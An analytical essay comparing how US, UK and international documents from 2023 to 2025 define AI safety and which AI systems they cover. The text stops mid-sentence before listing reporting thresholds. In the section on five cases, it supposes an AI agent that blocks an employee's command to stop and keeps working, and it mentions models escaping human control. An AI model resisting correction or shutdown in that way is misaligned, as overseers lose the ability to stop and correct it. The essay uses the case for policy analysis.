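# How Governments Defined AI Safety, 2023–2025

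## The documents and how each is laid out

"AI safety" is a general term for work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The term came into official use between October 2023 and January 2025. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on AI safety, and a US president signed an executive order and a national security memorandum that dealt with it. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and an international group of scientists wrote a report on AI safety for governments.

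Officials working on AI safety did not all have the same harms in mind. Almost all of them would include a chatbot that helps a novice build a biological weapon, but they would be less likely to agree on a hiring program that marks down women or software that puts a few thousand clerks out of work. Which harms a government includes in "AI safety" affects what its officials test and fund. A safety institute has a limited staff, and if its founders count discrimination as a safety problem, some of that staff will test models for biased answers. If the founders treat it as a civil rights problem instead, lawyers in another department will have to do that work, or it won't get done.

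### Six documents

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, not a statute, and a successor can withdraw it with a signature. The full text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has thirteen sections. Under the last section, agencies had to act within existing law and available funds, and nobody gained a right to enforce the order in court. Biden also excluded independent regulatory agencies from his definition of "agency", so he could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act.

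In section 4.2 of the order, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from private companies developing the largest AI models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws).

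President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Revocation alone did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, so Trump signed Executive Order 14179 later that month. In it, he told three of his advisers to review all of those actions (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance".

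The Bletchley Declaration came two days after Biden's order. Countries attending the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed the text on the first day, 1 November 2023, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Declaration does not state its legal status, but its wording leaves little doubt that it is a political statement, not a legally binding one. The countries "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "encourage", and they set themselves no deadlines, penalties or ratification procedure.

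In the same month Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, presented the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament. This founding paper turned an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body. It is a policy statement, not a law, and it makes clear that the institute has little power. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its access to models rested on pledges that companies had made to the Taskforce, and sharing information with it was voluntary. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continuing need. The institute remains part of the Department for Science, Innovation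 and Technology and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

Biden's order gives several tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce, but does not mention a safety institute. NIST (2024) dates the American institute to an announcement by Vice President Kamala Harris in November 2023. The institute released its strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as governments gathered for the next AI summit in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* presents it as an outline of the steps the institute planned to take. Such a plan directs an agency's own staff and puts no duty on companies. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

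Section 4.8 of the executive order told White House officials to draft what became Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, dated 24 October 2024. The best short guide to it is *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The public text is nearly 40 pages long, and a White House official had warned beforehand that another part would stay classified. The memorandum instructs federal departments and intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The memorandum mattered more to the US AI Safety Institute than the strategic vision did. CSIS quotes a senior Biden administration official who called it "a formal charter"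 for the institute.

The Memorandum's present standing is less clear than the order's. Because Biden had commissioned it through Executive Order 14110, it fell, on a plain reading, within the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. Trump then issued his own memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), with the subject line "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives 5 June as the date of signature. The new memorandum reportedly rescinds the old one, so the 2024 text is best read as a record of what the Biden administration wanted, not as current policy.

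Scientists wrote the last document, the International AI Safety Report. It began at the Bletchley summit, where countries agreed to develop a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group that would write it. The founding paper of the UK's institute assigned the writing to leading AI academics, supported by an advisory panel of representatives from the summit countries, and placed the secretariat in the institute. The report would summarise existing research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025.

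Because of that last rule, Bengio's group could name a harm without committing any office to act on it, whereas some office might have to act on a harm that Biden or Donelan named. A harm's inclusion in the Report is therefore weak evidence that any government had agreed to treat it as a safety matter.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | Later fate | Place of "safety" in the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
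| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, 30 October 2023 | Binding on federal agencies; reporting duties for some companies | Revoked 20 January 2025 | First of eight principles; section 4 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, 1 November 2023 | None; a political statement | New Zealand joined October 2024 | Throughout; "particular safety risks" in the fourth paragraph |
| Founding paper of the UK institute | UK technology secretary, November 2023 | Policy paper; the institute is not a regulator | Institute continues under a new name | Mission, functions and a separate list of definitions |
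| Strategic vision of the US institute | US Secretary of Commerce, 21 May 2024 | Agency plan | Institute continues under a new name | Three goals, sorted by type of activity |
| National Security Memorandum on AI | President Biden, 24 October 2024 | Binding on federal agencies | New memorandum signed June 2026 | Last part of the title; mostly tasks for the US institute |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists under Yoshua Bengio, interim May 2024, full January 2025 | None; no policy recommendations | – | The whole subject |

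### Where each text puts the word

The Declaration is only a few pages long but uses "safe" and "safety" in at least three ways. The first paragraph sets an ideal for all AI, which should be designed, developed, deployed and used "in a manner that is safe". The third paragraph lists "safety", between regulation and human oversight, among many matters that need attention, including fairness, bias mitigation, transparency, privacy and the protection of human rights. The fourth paragraph begins with "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, by which the signatories meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day and some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The risks it describes are deliberate misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it adds that frontier systems might amplify disinformation.

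The two paragraphs differ mainly in what the signatories promised to do. The signatories called everything in the third paragraph "critically important" and spoke of the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with it, so the break between the paragraphs should not be read as a ranking. For bias, privacy and the rest, they welcomed work already under way in other international bodies and resolved in general terms to cooperate on "the broad range of risks". For the frontier, they set an agenda: to identify shared safety risks and build the evidence on them, to develop national policies in response, and to support an international network of research on "frontier AI safety". A government that wanted to fund "AI safety" after Bletchley therefore had a work programme for frontier risks but only general commitments on the others. The two approaches overlap, since the signatories meant to pursue much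 of the frontier agenda through existing international bodies too.

Biden's order has the most orderly layout of the six documents. Section 2 lists eight principles, and each has its own operative section later.

| Principle in section 2 | Section with the instructions |
|---|---|
| (a) AI must be safe and secure | 4 |
| (b) Responsible innovation, competition and collaboration | 5 |
| (c) Support for American workers | 6 |
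| (d) Equity and civil rights | 7 |
| (e) Protection of consumers, patients, passengers and students | 8 |
| (f) Privacy and civil liberties | 9 |
| (g) The federal government's own use of AI | 10 |
| (h) American leadership abroad | 11 |

Section 4, on safety and security, covers testing guidelines; the company reports; critical infrastructure; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; the labelling of AI-generated content; models whose weights anyone can download; security reviews of federal data; and the order for the Memorandum. Judging by the section headings alone, Washington did not treat discrimination, job losses or privacy as safety matters in 2023.

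The order uses different tools under different headings. Section 4 contains the reporting duties for AI developers. In the sections on workers, civil rights and consumers, Biden mostly asked for studies, guidance and better coordination in enforcing existing laws, and asked independent regulators to consider using the powers they had. A harm's place in the order therefore affected who dealt with it and how forcefully they could act.

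The order also uses the word "safety" outside section 4. In section 8, Biden told the Department of Health and Human Services to establish an "AI safety program" for hospitals, which would track clinical errors that harm patients, expressly including harm "through bias or discrimination". In section 10, he asked for minimum safeguards wherever the government's own AI affects people's "rights or safety". Section 4 itself includes work on preventing AI systems from producing sexual images of children and of real people without their consent, which has little to do with the biological and cyber threats covered around it. The layout shows what the drafters emphasized, but that falls short of a definition of safety.

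The UK's founding paper sets out the institute's mission, then its three functions (evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research on safety, and exchanging information), then partnerships, funding and staff, and ends with a list of definitions. A box gives the priorities for the institute's first evaluations under four headings: dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help malicious people; societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination; system safety and security; and loss of control. Within days of each other, Biden gave most of the work on AI bias to civil rights offices and the departments of labour and housing, while Donelan, at least on paper, made bias something for a safety institute to test.

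The goals in the US strategic vision are harder to compare because they are organized by activity rather than by harm. The institute was to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities around it. All three goals could apply to biological weapons or to biased medical software.

According to CSIS, the Memorandum has three objectives: to keep the United States ahead in advanced AI, to speed up the use of frontier AI in national security agencies, and to build rules for governing that use. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that officials are slower to try a system if they doubt it is reliable, so assurance about safety "will actually enable us to move faster". On that argument, safety is partly a means to adoption, which is a different role from the one it has in the Declaration.

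### Definitions and mandates

These texts contain both definitions, which set what a term covers, and mandates, which set what an office must or may do. Much confusion about the texts comes from treating the two as the same. A government's definition of AI safety can include a harm that no safety official is assigned to work on.

The UK paper contains both a definition of AI safety and a mandate for the institute, several pages apart. The working definition covers almost any type of harm, to anyone, from AI in general. The mandate is mostly narrower. The institute's mission is to minimise surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and its scope is the most advanced general-purpose models, plus specialised systems with a high potential for harm. The mandate is broader than the definition in one respect, because it also includes "AI security", which the paper defines separately as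 the protection of AI systems from attack and theft.

The American texts assign many tasks but define much less. Section 3 of Biden's order has 33 entries, including "omics", "Open RAN" and "self-healing network", but none for "safety", so agencies had to work out its meaning from their tasks. Those tasks became more specific a year later. According to CSIS, Biden used the Memorandum to make the US institute the main point of contact for companies on AI testing, and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were meant to look for capabilities that might threaten national security. The institute's daily work came to focus on such testing without anyone having to redefine "AI safety".

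These documents set the boundary of safety in four ways. Some define safety in a sentence. They also specify which AI systems they cover, which can exclude a harm without mentioning it. They name particular harms, and they assign some harms to other bodies.

Suppose that a program that screens tenants for landlords wrongly rejects applicants of one ethnic group. This harm clearly falls within the UK paper's definition of AI safety, and the UK's safety institute planned to test for systemic discrimination. But the institute would most likely never examine this program, because it is not an advanced general-purpose model and probably not the sort of high-risk specialised system that the institute was meant to cover. Biden's order has no definition that settles whether the harm is a safety problem, and the program is far too small to trigger the reporting duties in section 4. But Biden named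 housing discrimination as a harm, and in section 7, which deals with civil rights, he told the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on tenant screening within 180 days.

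## How the documents define AI safety in words

Only three of the six documents define safety: the UK institute's founding paper, the Memorandum and the International AI Safety Report. All three definitions are based on harm, and they differ mostly in what else they require. The British definition covers any harm from AI, while the American one covers harm only if somebody misused the system or something went wrong with it.

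### The British wording

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the Bletchley meeting last updated the day before the meeting opened, says that AI safety "does not currently have a universally agreed definition" and suggests thinking of it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms can be deliberate or accidental, so the definition covers both a fraudster's use of a chatbot and a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine. They can affect individuals, groups, organizations, nations or the whole world, and can be of many types, "including but not limited to" physical, psychological and economic ones.

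The officials' definition sets no minimum for how severe or likely the harm must be, or for how advanced the system must be. It covers a chatbot that leaves one user feeling miserable, because that is psychological harm to an individual. The officials set limits of that kind separately, by announcing that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

In the institute's founding paper, the UK government kept the summit's sentence but added "understanding" to prevention and mitigation, and "social" to the types of harm. The institute had no power to make a company change anything, so under the summit's wording one could have questioned how much of its work was AI safety. With "understanding" included, studying a harm counts as safety work even if nobody prevents anything as a result. Adding "social" changes less, because the list of harms was already open, but it makes clear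 that the definition covers the loss of public trust in true information, which is hard to call physical, psychological or economic.

Donelan seems to have intended this breadth. In her foreword she wrote that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, and that it could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". Still, the paper offers only "working definitions" for its own purposes, acknowledges disagreement over several terms, and does not define "harm".

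### The American wording

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) does not define "safety", but its first principle, that AI must be "safe and secure", suggests what the term covers. Under that principle, testing should help ensure that systems work as intended, withstand misuse and comply with federal law. Because federal law bans sex discrimination in hiring, a hiring program that discriminated by sex would also fall short of the safety principle, even though the order's instructions on discrimination are in another section.

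The order also uses the phrase "unsafe capabilities" in defining "dual-use foundation model", its category for large models that could pose serious risks. These capabilities include helping amateurs obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and escaping human control. An agency that started from this phrase would have listed far fewer safety problems than one that started from the principle.

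The US institute's strategic vision of May 2024 describes what the field of AI safety "encompasses", which is looser than a definition, and lists the lack of accepted definitions among the problems to solve. NIST presented the vision as resting on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science, but neither would help an official decide whether a biased program is a safety problem.

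A formal American definition came only in October 2024, with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Section 7 adopts the order's definitions and adds several more, including one for "AI safety". It is a long sentence, best taken in pieces:

- AI safety consists of "mechanisms" by which individuals and organizations "minimize and mitigate the potential for harm". A content filter would be such a mechanism, and so would a test before release. Studying a harm would count only if it served that end.
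- The harm is to "individuals and society". The drafters did not list types of harm, so they did not exclude economic or psychological ones.
- The harm must be of a sort that can result from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior".
- These causes apply to AI models, to the systems that integrate them, and to "the ways in which they are used".

The five causes overlap, but each is a way for something to go wrong. In malicious use, a person means to do harm. Misapplication presumably means giving a system a job it is not fit for, such as letting a general chatbot diagnose patients. The other three cover systems that break down, cause mishaps or do things nobody wanted.

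The semicolons between "AI models", "the systems that integrate them" and "the ways in which they are used" make it possible, but not very plausible, to read the ways of using AI as a separate source of harm. Any harmful use would then count, including one that went exactly to plan, and the drafters would have had little reason to mention malicious use and misapplication, which are both ways of using AI.

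The White House also used "safety" by itself in a narrower sense, close to the one engineers use. Biden repeatedly told agencies to protect "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety", a list that would be odd if safety already included the other items. A list of risks from the government's own use of AI also separates danger to human life or property from discrimination.

### The engineers' sense and the Report's

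*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes what "safe" usually means in safety science, the discipline behind international standards for industrial electronics and cars. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so a safe system can still hurt someone. They count only damage to human health, property and the environment as harm. The damage is usually direct and physical, although severe psychological injury also counts.

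NIST defined safety in much the same way in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organizations. As quoted in Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview*, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The framework's executive summary also mentions risks to groups, communities and society, but NIST did not use "safe" for all of them. Biden's order then told NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, and told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. An American official looking for the missing definition in late 2023 would quite likely have come across this one.

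Fearnley and Habli call the later widening "concept creep", a term coined by the psychologist Nick Haslam for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child, and now includes the shunning of an adult colleague. They argue that AI safety has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and also to milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing. Extinction is a slightly odd example of a new kind of harm, since it is harm to human health on the largest possible scale, but it is new in that engineers have no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

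The British definition has crept in both directions. Fearnley and Habli say creep can draw attention to suffering that people used to overlook but can also trivialize the worst cases, and they do not decide whether it is good or bad overall. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) traces part of the pressure for a broader definition to governments, which have argued alongside researchers that reducing physical harm is necessary but not enough.

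The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines safety in its glossary as an AI system's property of "avoiding harmful outputs", such as giving users dangerous information, being used for nefarious purposes, or having "costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings". One can test a particular model for this property, but not for safety under the British definition, which treats safety as something that people do.

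The Report covers more than its glossary entry for "safety" suggests. Of its thirteen headings for particular risks, four concern malicious use, three concern malfunctions and six concern "systemic risks". The glossary explains systemic risks as broader societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems", and the examples include labour market effects and environmental damage. A developer can't remove such risks by making a model's outputs less harmful, so the "safety" entry wouldn't lead a reader to expect much of this group.

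### AI security

The British paper and the Memorandum both define "AI security" separately from AI safety. The UK government defined it as protecting AI models, and systems that contain them, from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information about them. This covered both ordinary hacking and attacks on weaknesses peculiar to machine learning. The White House defined it as practices that protect AI systems, including training data and models' abilities, from "cyber and physical attacks, thefts, and damage". This definition does not say that damage must be malicious, so a flood in a data centre might count. Bengio and colleagues define security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code.

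These definitions are similar enough to treat as one. AI safety means protecting people from harm that an AI system causes or helps someone cause. AI security usually means protecting the system itself from attackers, but the UK institute used "security" in a broader sense when it put the word in its name in 2025.

### Five cases

The table applies each definition to five cases. It leaves aside which AI systems a document covers and which office would have to act.

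| Case | UK founding paper | Memorandum | Report's glossary | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Safety | Safety: malicious use | Safety: dangerous information | Safety, if the defined conditions include misuse |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Safety | Probably safety: unintended behaviour | Probably safety: a malfunction | Not safety |
| An agent resists correction | Safety, if harm could follow | Safety: unintended behaviour | Unclear | Depends on what the agent controls |
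| Thieves steal model weights | Security; safety if they do harm with the model | Security; safety if they do harm with the model | Security; safety if they do harm with the model | A separate heading, "secure and resilient" |
| A system that works as intended replaces workers | Safety | Not safety, on the likelier reading | Not safety; a systemic risk | Not safety |

The definitions all class an AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen as unsafe, with one possible exception. NIST's definition covers only harm that occurs "under defined conditions". Engineers normally base such conditions on how they expect people to use a product, and a terrorist's use may fall outside them. If the developer includes hostile users in its conditions, NIST's definition gives the same result as the others.

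Suppose next that a company's hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men because it learned from the company's past decisions. Some women lose income, which is economic harm to individuals and to a group, so the British definition applies whether or not anyone intended it. The Memorandum's definition also requires a cause. "Unintended behavior" fits if nobody wanted the ranking, but the vendor might reply that it built the program to copy the company's past decisions and that the program does so perfectly. The definition does not specify whose intentions count. Biden's instructions to the US institute suggest that his staff would have treated the ranking as a safety problem, since the instructions called for voluntary safety testing to address discrimination and bias "as appropriate". Bengio and colleagues also put bias under malfunctions. By NIST's wording, however, the program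 is safe because it endangers nobody's life, health or property, though an engineer who accepted that could still call it unfair and illegal.

An AI agent that resists correction is harder to classify under a definition based on harm. Suppose an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, is sorting a company's files. An employee tells it to stop, and it blocks the command and carries on. So far it has hurt nobody. The case fits the British definition only because a system that people can't stop might do harm later, so an official has to forecast that harm before calling it a safety problem. The Memorandum covers the case more directly, since the behaviour is plainly unintended and the potential for harm is enough. The Report's glossary entry fits the case poorly, because blocking a command is not an "output" in the ordinary sense and sorting files is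 hardly a high-stakes setting. The entry is probably just loosely drafted, since the Report has a whole section on loss of control. Under NIST's definition, the classification would depend on whether the agent was running a power station or a filing system.

If thieves copy a model's weights from a company's servers, the theft is a security matter under every definition that mentions security. It can also lead to a safety problem, because the thieves might remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack people. Under the Memorandum, protecting the weights can therefore serve both security and safety, since it is also a "mechanism" that reduces the potential for harm. Biden had another reason to protect them. The Memorandum classes model weights as "critical technical artifacts", which would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities, and it deals with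 them in a section on foreign intelligence threats. If a rival power stole the weights and used them only to design better batteries, nobody would be physically hurt, but the US government would still have regarded the theft as a serious loss.

An insurer might buy a system that handles claims accurately and satisfies customers, then dismiss two thousand clerks. Under the British definition, this is economic harm from AI to a group of people, and therefore a matter of AI safety. Under the Memorandum, it most likely is not, because nobody used the system maliciously or for the wrong job, and it did not fail, cause an accident or behave in a way its owners did not intend. The American definition generally leaves out harm that people foresee and accept for the sake of something else. It could exclude pollution from a data centre for the same reason.

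That gap is a weakness if one wants officials to consider AI's whole effect on society. The British definition has a different problem in the case of the clerks, because it doesn't define "harm". The dismissed clerks are worse off, but the insurer's customers may get cheaper policies, and other firms may eventually hire some of the clerks for better jobs. An official can't tell from the definition whether to count only the dismissals or the overall result. The Memorandum mostly avoids that question by making the first test whether something has gone wrong.

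### Is the wide definition the better one?

The British definition is close to one that the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend at length in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They expressly include economic harms, so a project to help the insurer's clerks would probably qualify.

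Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this view with two narrower ones. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is work that applies safety engineering methods to AI. They ask which meaning would best serve two purposes: explaining what the accepted examples of AI safety research have in common, and helping to reduce harm. They don't try to settle the matter by finding out what most researchers mean by the term.

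On the first purpose, they point out that much technical work is not tied to any one type of harm. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from. Researchers who treat only one of these as a safety problem will tend to miss the common cause. The Engineering Conception has the opposite fault of excluding some of the field's best-known theory, such as the argument that an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power whatever its goals.

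Some evidence suggests that the field of AI safety is already broad in practice. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a survey of published research in which a very small fraction of papers dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy. But the survey included papers from established safety-engineering outlets, which must have raised the share of practical papers.

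Harding and Kirk-Giannini are less careful about existing definitions. They cite several as versions of their own, including one from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. That definition depends on the cause of the harm and is narrower than the Memorandum's. Taken literally, it would exclude the cases of the clerks and the terrorist whose chatbot does exactly what he asks. The definitions all concern harm, but they differ considerably on which harms count.

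For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organized around one conception. The community with the wide conception chooses projects and experts only by how much they can be expected to reduce harm. The other two exclude some projects and experts from the start, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that those communities would probably reduce harm less.

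This argument is hard to fault if people can tell which projects are best, since picking the ten best from the whole pile will do at least as well as picking ten from part of it. But officials often can't tell, and their mistakes may favor harms that already have victims and statistics, because it is easier to win money for those than for a harm that has never happened. If that bias is strong, reserving some money for catastrophes could produce better choices than open competition.

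Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe a bias in the opposite direction. Technical work is easier to do and check on systems that already exist. If only future catastrophes count as AI safety, researchers must also claim that their results will carry over to future systems, and those who bother to do so will mostly be people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. Two teams could run much the same experiments, and only one would be doing "AI safety". Both biases seem plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini give no measurements of either, so their case for the second purpose is weaker than their case for the first.

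They also answer the objection that such a wide definition is trivial. They say plenty of ethical work on AI isn't about reducing harm and so falls outside the definition, such as work on whether those who hold power over AI hold it legitimately, what justice requires for people AI has already harmed, and how AI could allow new forms of political representation. This is a fair answer, but the boundary isn't sharp, because Donelan's worry about "unaccountable power" can be described as a question of either legitimacy or social harm.

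A more serious objection, at least for a government, is that a definition that covers every harm sets no priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar worry, that a wide conception would take effort away from preventing catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to on its merits, though they suspect it would not. This does not help a director with thirty staff decide what to work on when the definition covers both pandemics and rude chatbots. The engineers ranked risks by likelihood and severity and stopped when the remaining risk was acceptable. The British definition has no such rule, so the priorities had to come from the institute's mandate.

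An institute's mandate can reasonably be narrower than the definition of AI safety behind it. The UK government argued in the founding paper that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Universities can study biased outputs without security clearance. A state institute therefore has reason to spend more time on weapons than on bias, even if bias is fully a safety problem.

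Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one that guides their decisions, and they regard a gap between the two as a fault in a research field. In a government, such a gap may result from different offices dividing the work. It becomes a fault if no other office has the staff or powers to deal with what the safety officials leave out.

The wide label may also have a political disadvantage. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people now associate "AI safety" with "wokeness", and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. That is one writer's opinion, but it is plausible that an attack on one cause can damage others that share its name. A narrow label may sound like science fiction, and in 2023 Donelan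 felt it necessary to quote the mathematician I.J. Good's remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

Habli (2025) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that quick and lasting progress is unlikely unless people agree on what counts as a safe use of AI. This seems too pessimistic for some harms. British and American officials did not need a common definition to work together on pathogens, because both of their definitions cover AI help with a pathogen. But they would need one to agree on whether a safety institute should deal with the case of the insurer's clerks.

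## Which AI systems the documents cover

A government can define AI safety to include every kind of harm and still have its safety officials look at very few AI systems. The UK institute, for example, would probably never examine the tenant-screening program, although the British definition covers the harm the program does.

The Declaration, the UK paper, the order, the Memorandum and the Report each cover only some AI systems, which they describe mainly as frontier AI, dual-use foundation models or general-purpose AI. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which the UK government's guide to the Bletchley summit defines as AI designed to perform a specific task. A narrow system cannot automatically apply what it learns from that task to others.

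### Frontier AI

The Declaration defines frontier models as general-purpose models that could match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today's" means November 2023, the category grows every year as cheaper models catch up with the best ones of 2023. If it means the date of reading, the category stays small, but a model leaves it when competitors surpass it, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. The second reading is more likely, since the UK government promised in its guide to work out where the frontier was and where it might advance.

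A scope that moves with the frontier suits an institute whose mission is to avoid surprise, because the newest models are the most likely to cause one. It is less suited to preventing harm, because a criminal could still use a model that has fallen well behind the frontier. Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can then withdraw all the copies.

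The British texts also cover some narrow AI. The guide explains that nobody can know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems will be, and that general systems may use narrow ones as tools. In the founding paper, the UK government put a narrow system within the institute's scope if it "has high potential for harm", but did not say how high. Because the paper counts economic harm, a credit-scoring program that a bank uses on millions of people could qualify on the wording alone. Officials probably did not have such a program in mind. According to the guide, only "a small number" of very specific narrow systems are expected to be dangerous, and its main examples of harm are biological and cyber attacks, so a program that designs toxins fits better.

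Biden's Memorandum defines a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) or in similar assessments, which excludes narrow AI. The definition covers capable models whether or not they are dangerous, and a high score may not mean much outside the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Elsewhere, the Memorandum does address some specialized models, requiring agencies that released dual-use models trained substantially on biological or chemical data to follow the US institute's guidance where feasible.

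### General-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report* calls a model general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It calls a system general-purpose if the system is based on such a model, as the ChatGPT app was based on GPT-4. A system that only ranks job applicants is therefore general-purpose if a company made it by adapting a general-purpose model. If the company built the ranking program from scratch, the system is narrow and its risks are outside the Report's scope.

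A general-purpose system's tasks can all lie within a single field. The Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition that such models can also help predict how proteins interact. A British official might instead call AlphaFold 3 a narrow system and then consider its potential for harm, so the two texts could cover the same model for different reasons.

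The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concentrated on general-purpose AI and gave limited writing time as one reason. The January 2025 edition kept this focus despite several more months of writing time, explaining only that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and that its risks were less studied and understood. The 2026 edition is narrower, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and no longer addresses bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impacts as the 2025 edition did.

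*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the Report's definition for research planning and gives self-driving cars as an example of what is out of scope. It followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. A safety engineer would find this exclusion odd, since a self-driving car that fails can kill people directly.

### The dual-use foundation model

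The White House wrote the most detailed definition of the five into section 3 of the executive order. A dual-use foundation model has to meet several conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled material, for instance by predicting the next word.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
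- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order's three examples of such tasks concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from human control. The order introduces them with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. A model that could help someone disrupt the banking system might qualify as a risk to the national economy, but it would be much harder to argue that a chatbot that gives biased career advice qualifies.

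A model stays in the category even if its developer adds safeguards. For example, a chatbot capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent still counts if its developer has trained it to refuse. This is sensible because users often find ways around safeguards, and someone who steals the model's weights may be able to remove them.

However, the definition is hard to apply before a model exists, because officials need to test the model to find out whether it could help a novice build a weapon. Biden wanted companies to report planned training as well as finished models, so in section 4.2 he applied the reporting duties to "potential" dual-use foundation models and used computing power to decide which ones to include.

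| Document | Term | What brings a model in | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Some that could cause harm |
| UK founding paper | Advanced or frontier AI | At the cutting edge of the technology | Those with high potential for harm |
| Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | Size, breadth and dangerous abilities; computing power for the reporting duty | A separate reporting threshold for biological models |
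| Memorandum | Frontier AI model | Near the best on benchmarks | Not in the definition |
| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose AI | Can do a wide variety of tasks, even within one field | Out of scope |

### The reporting thresholds

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the White House set three interim thresholds:

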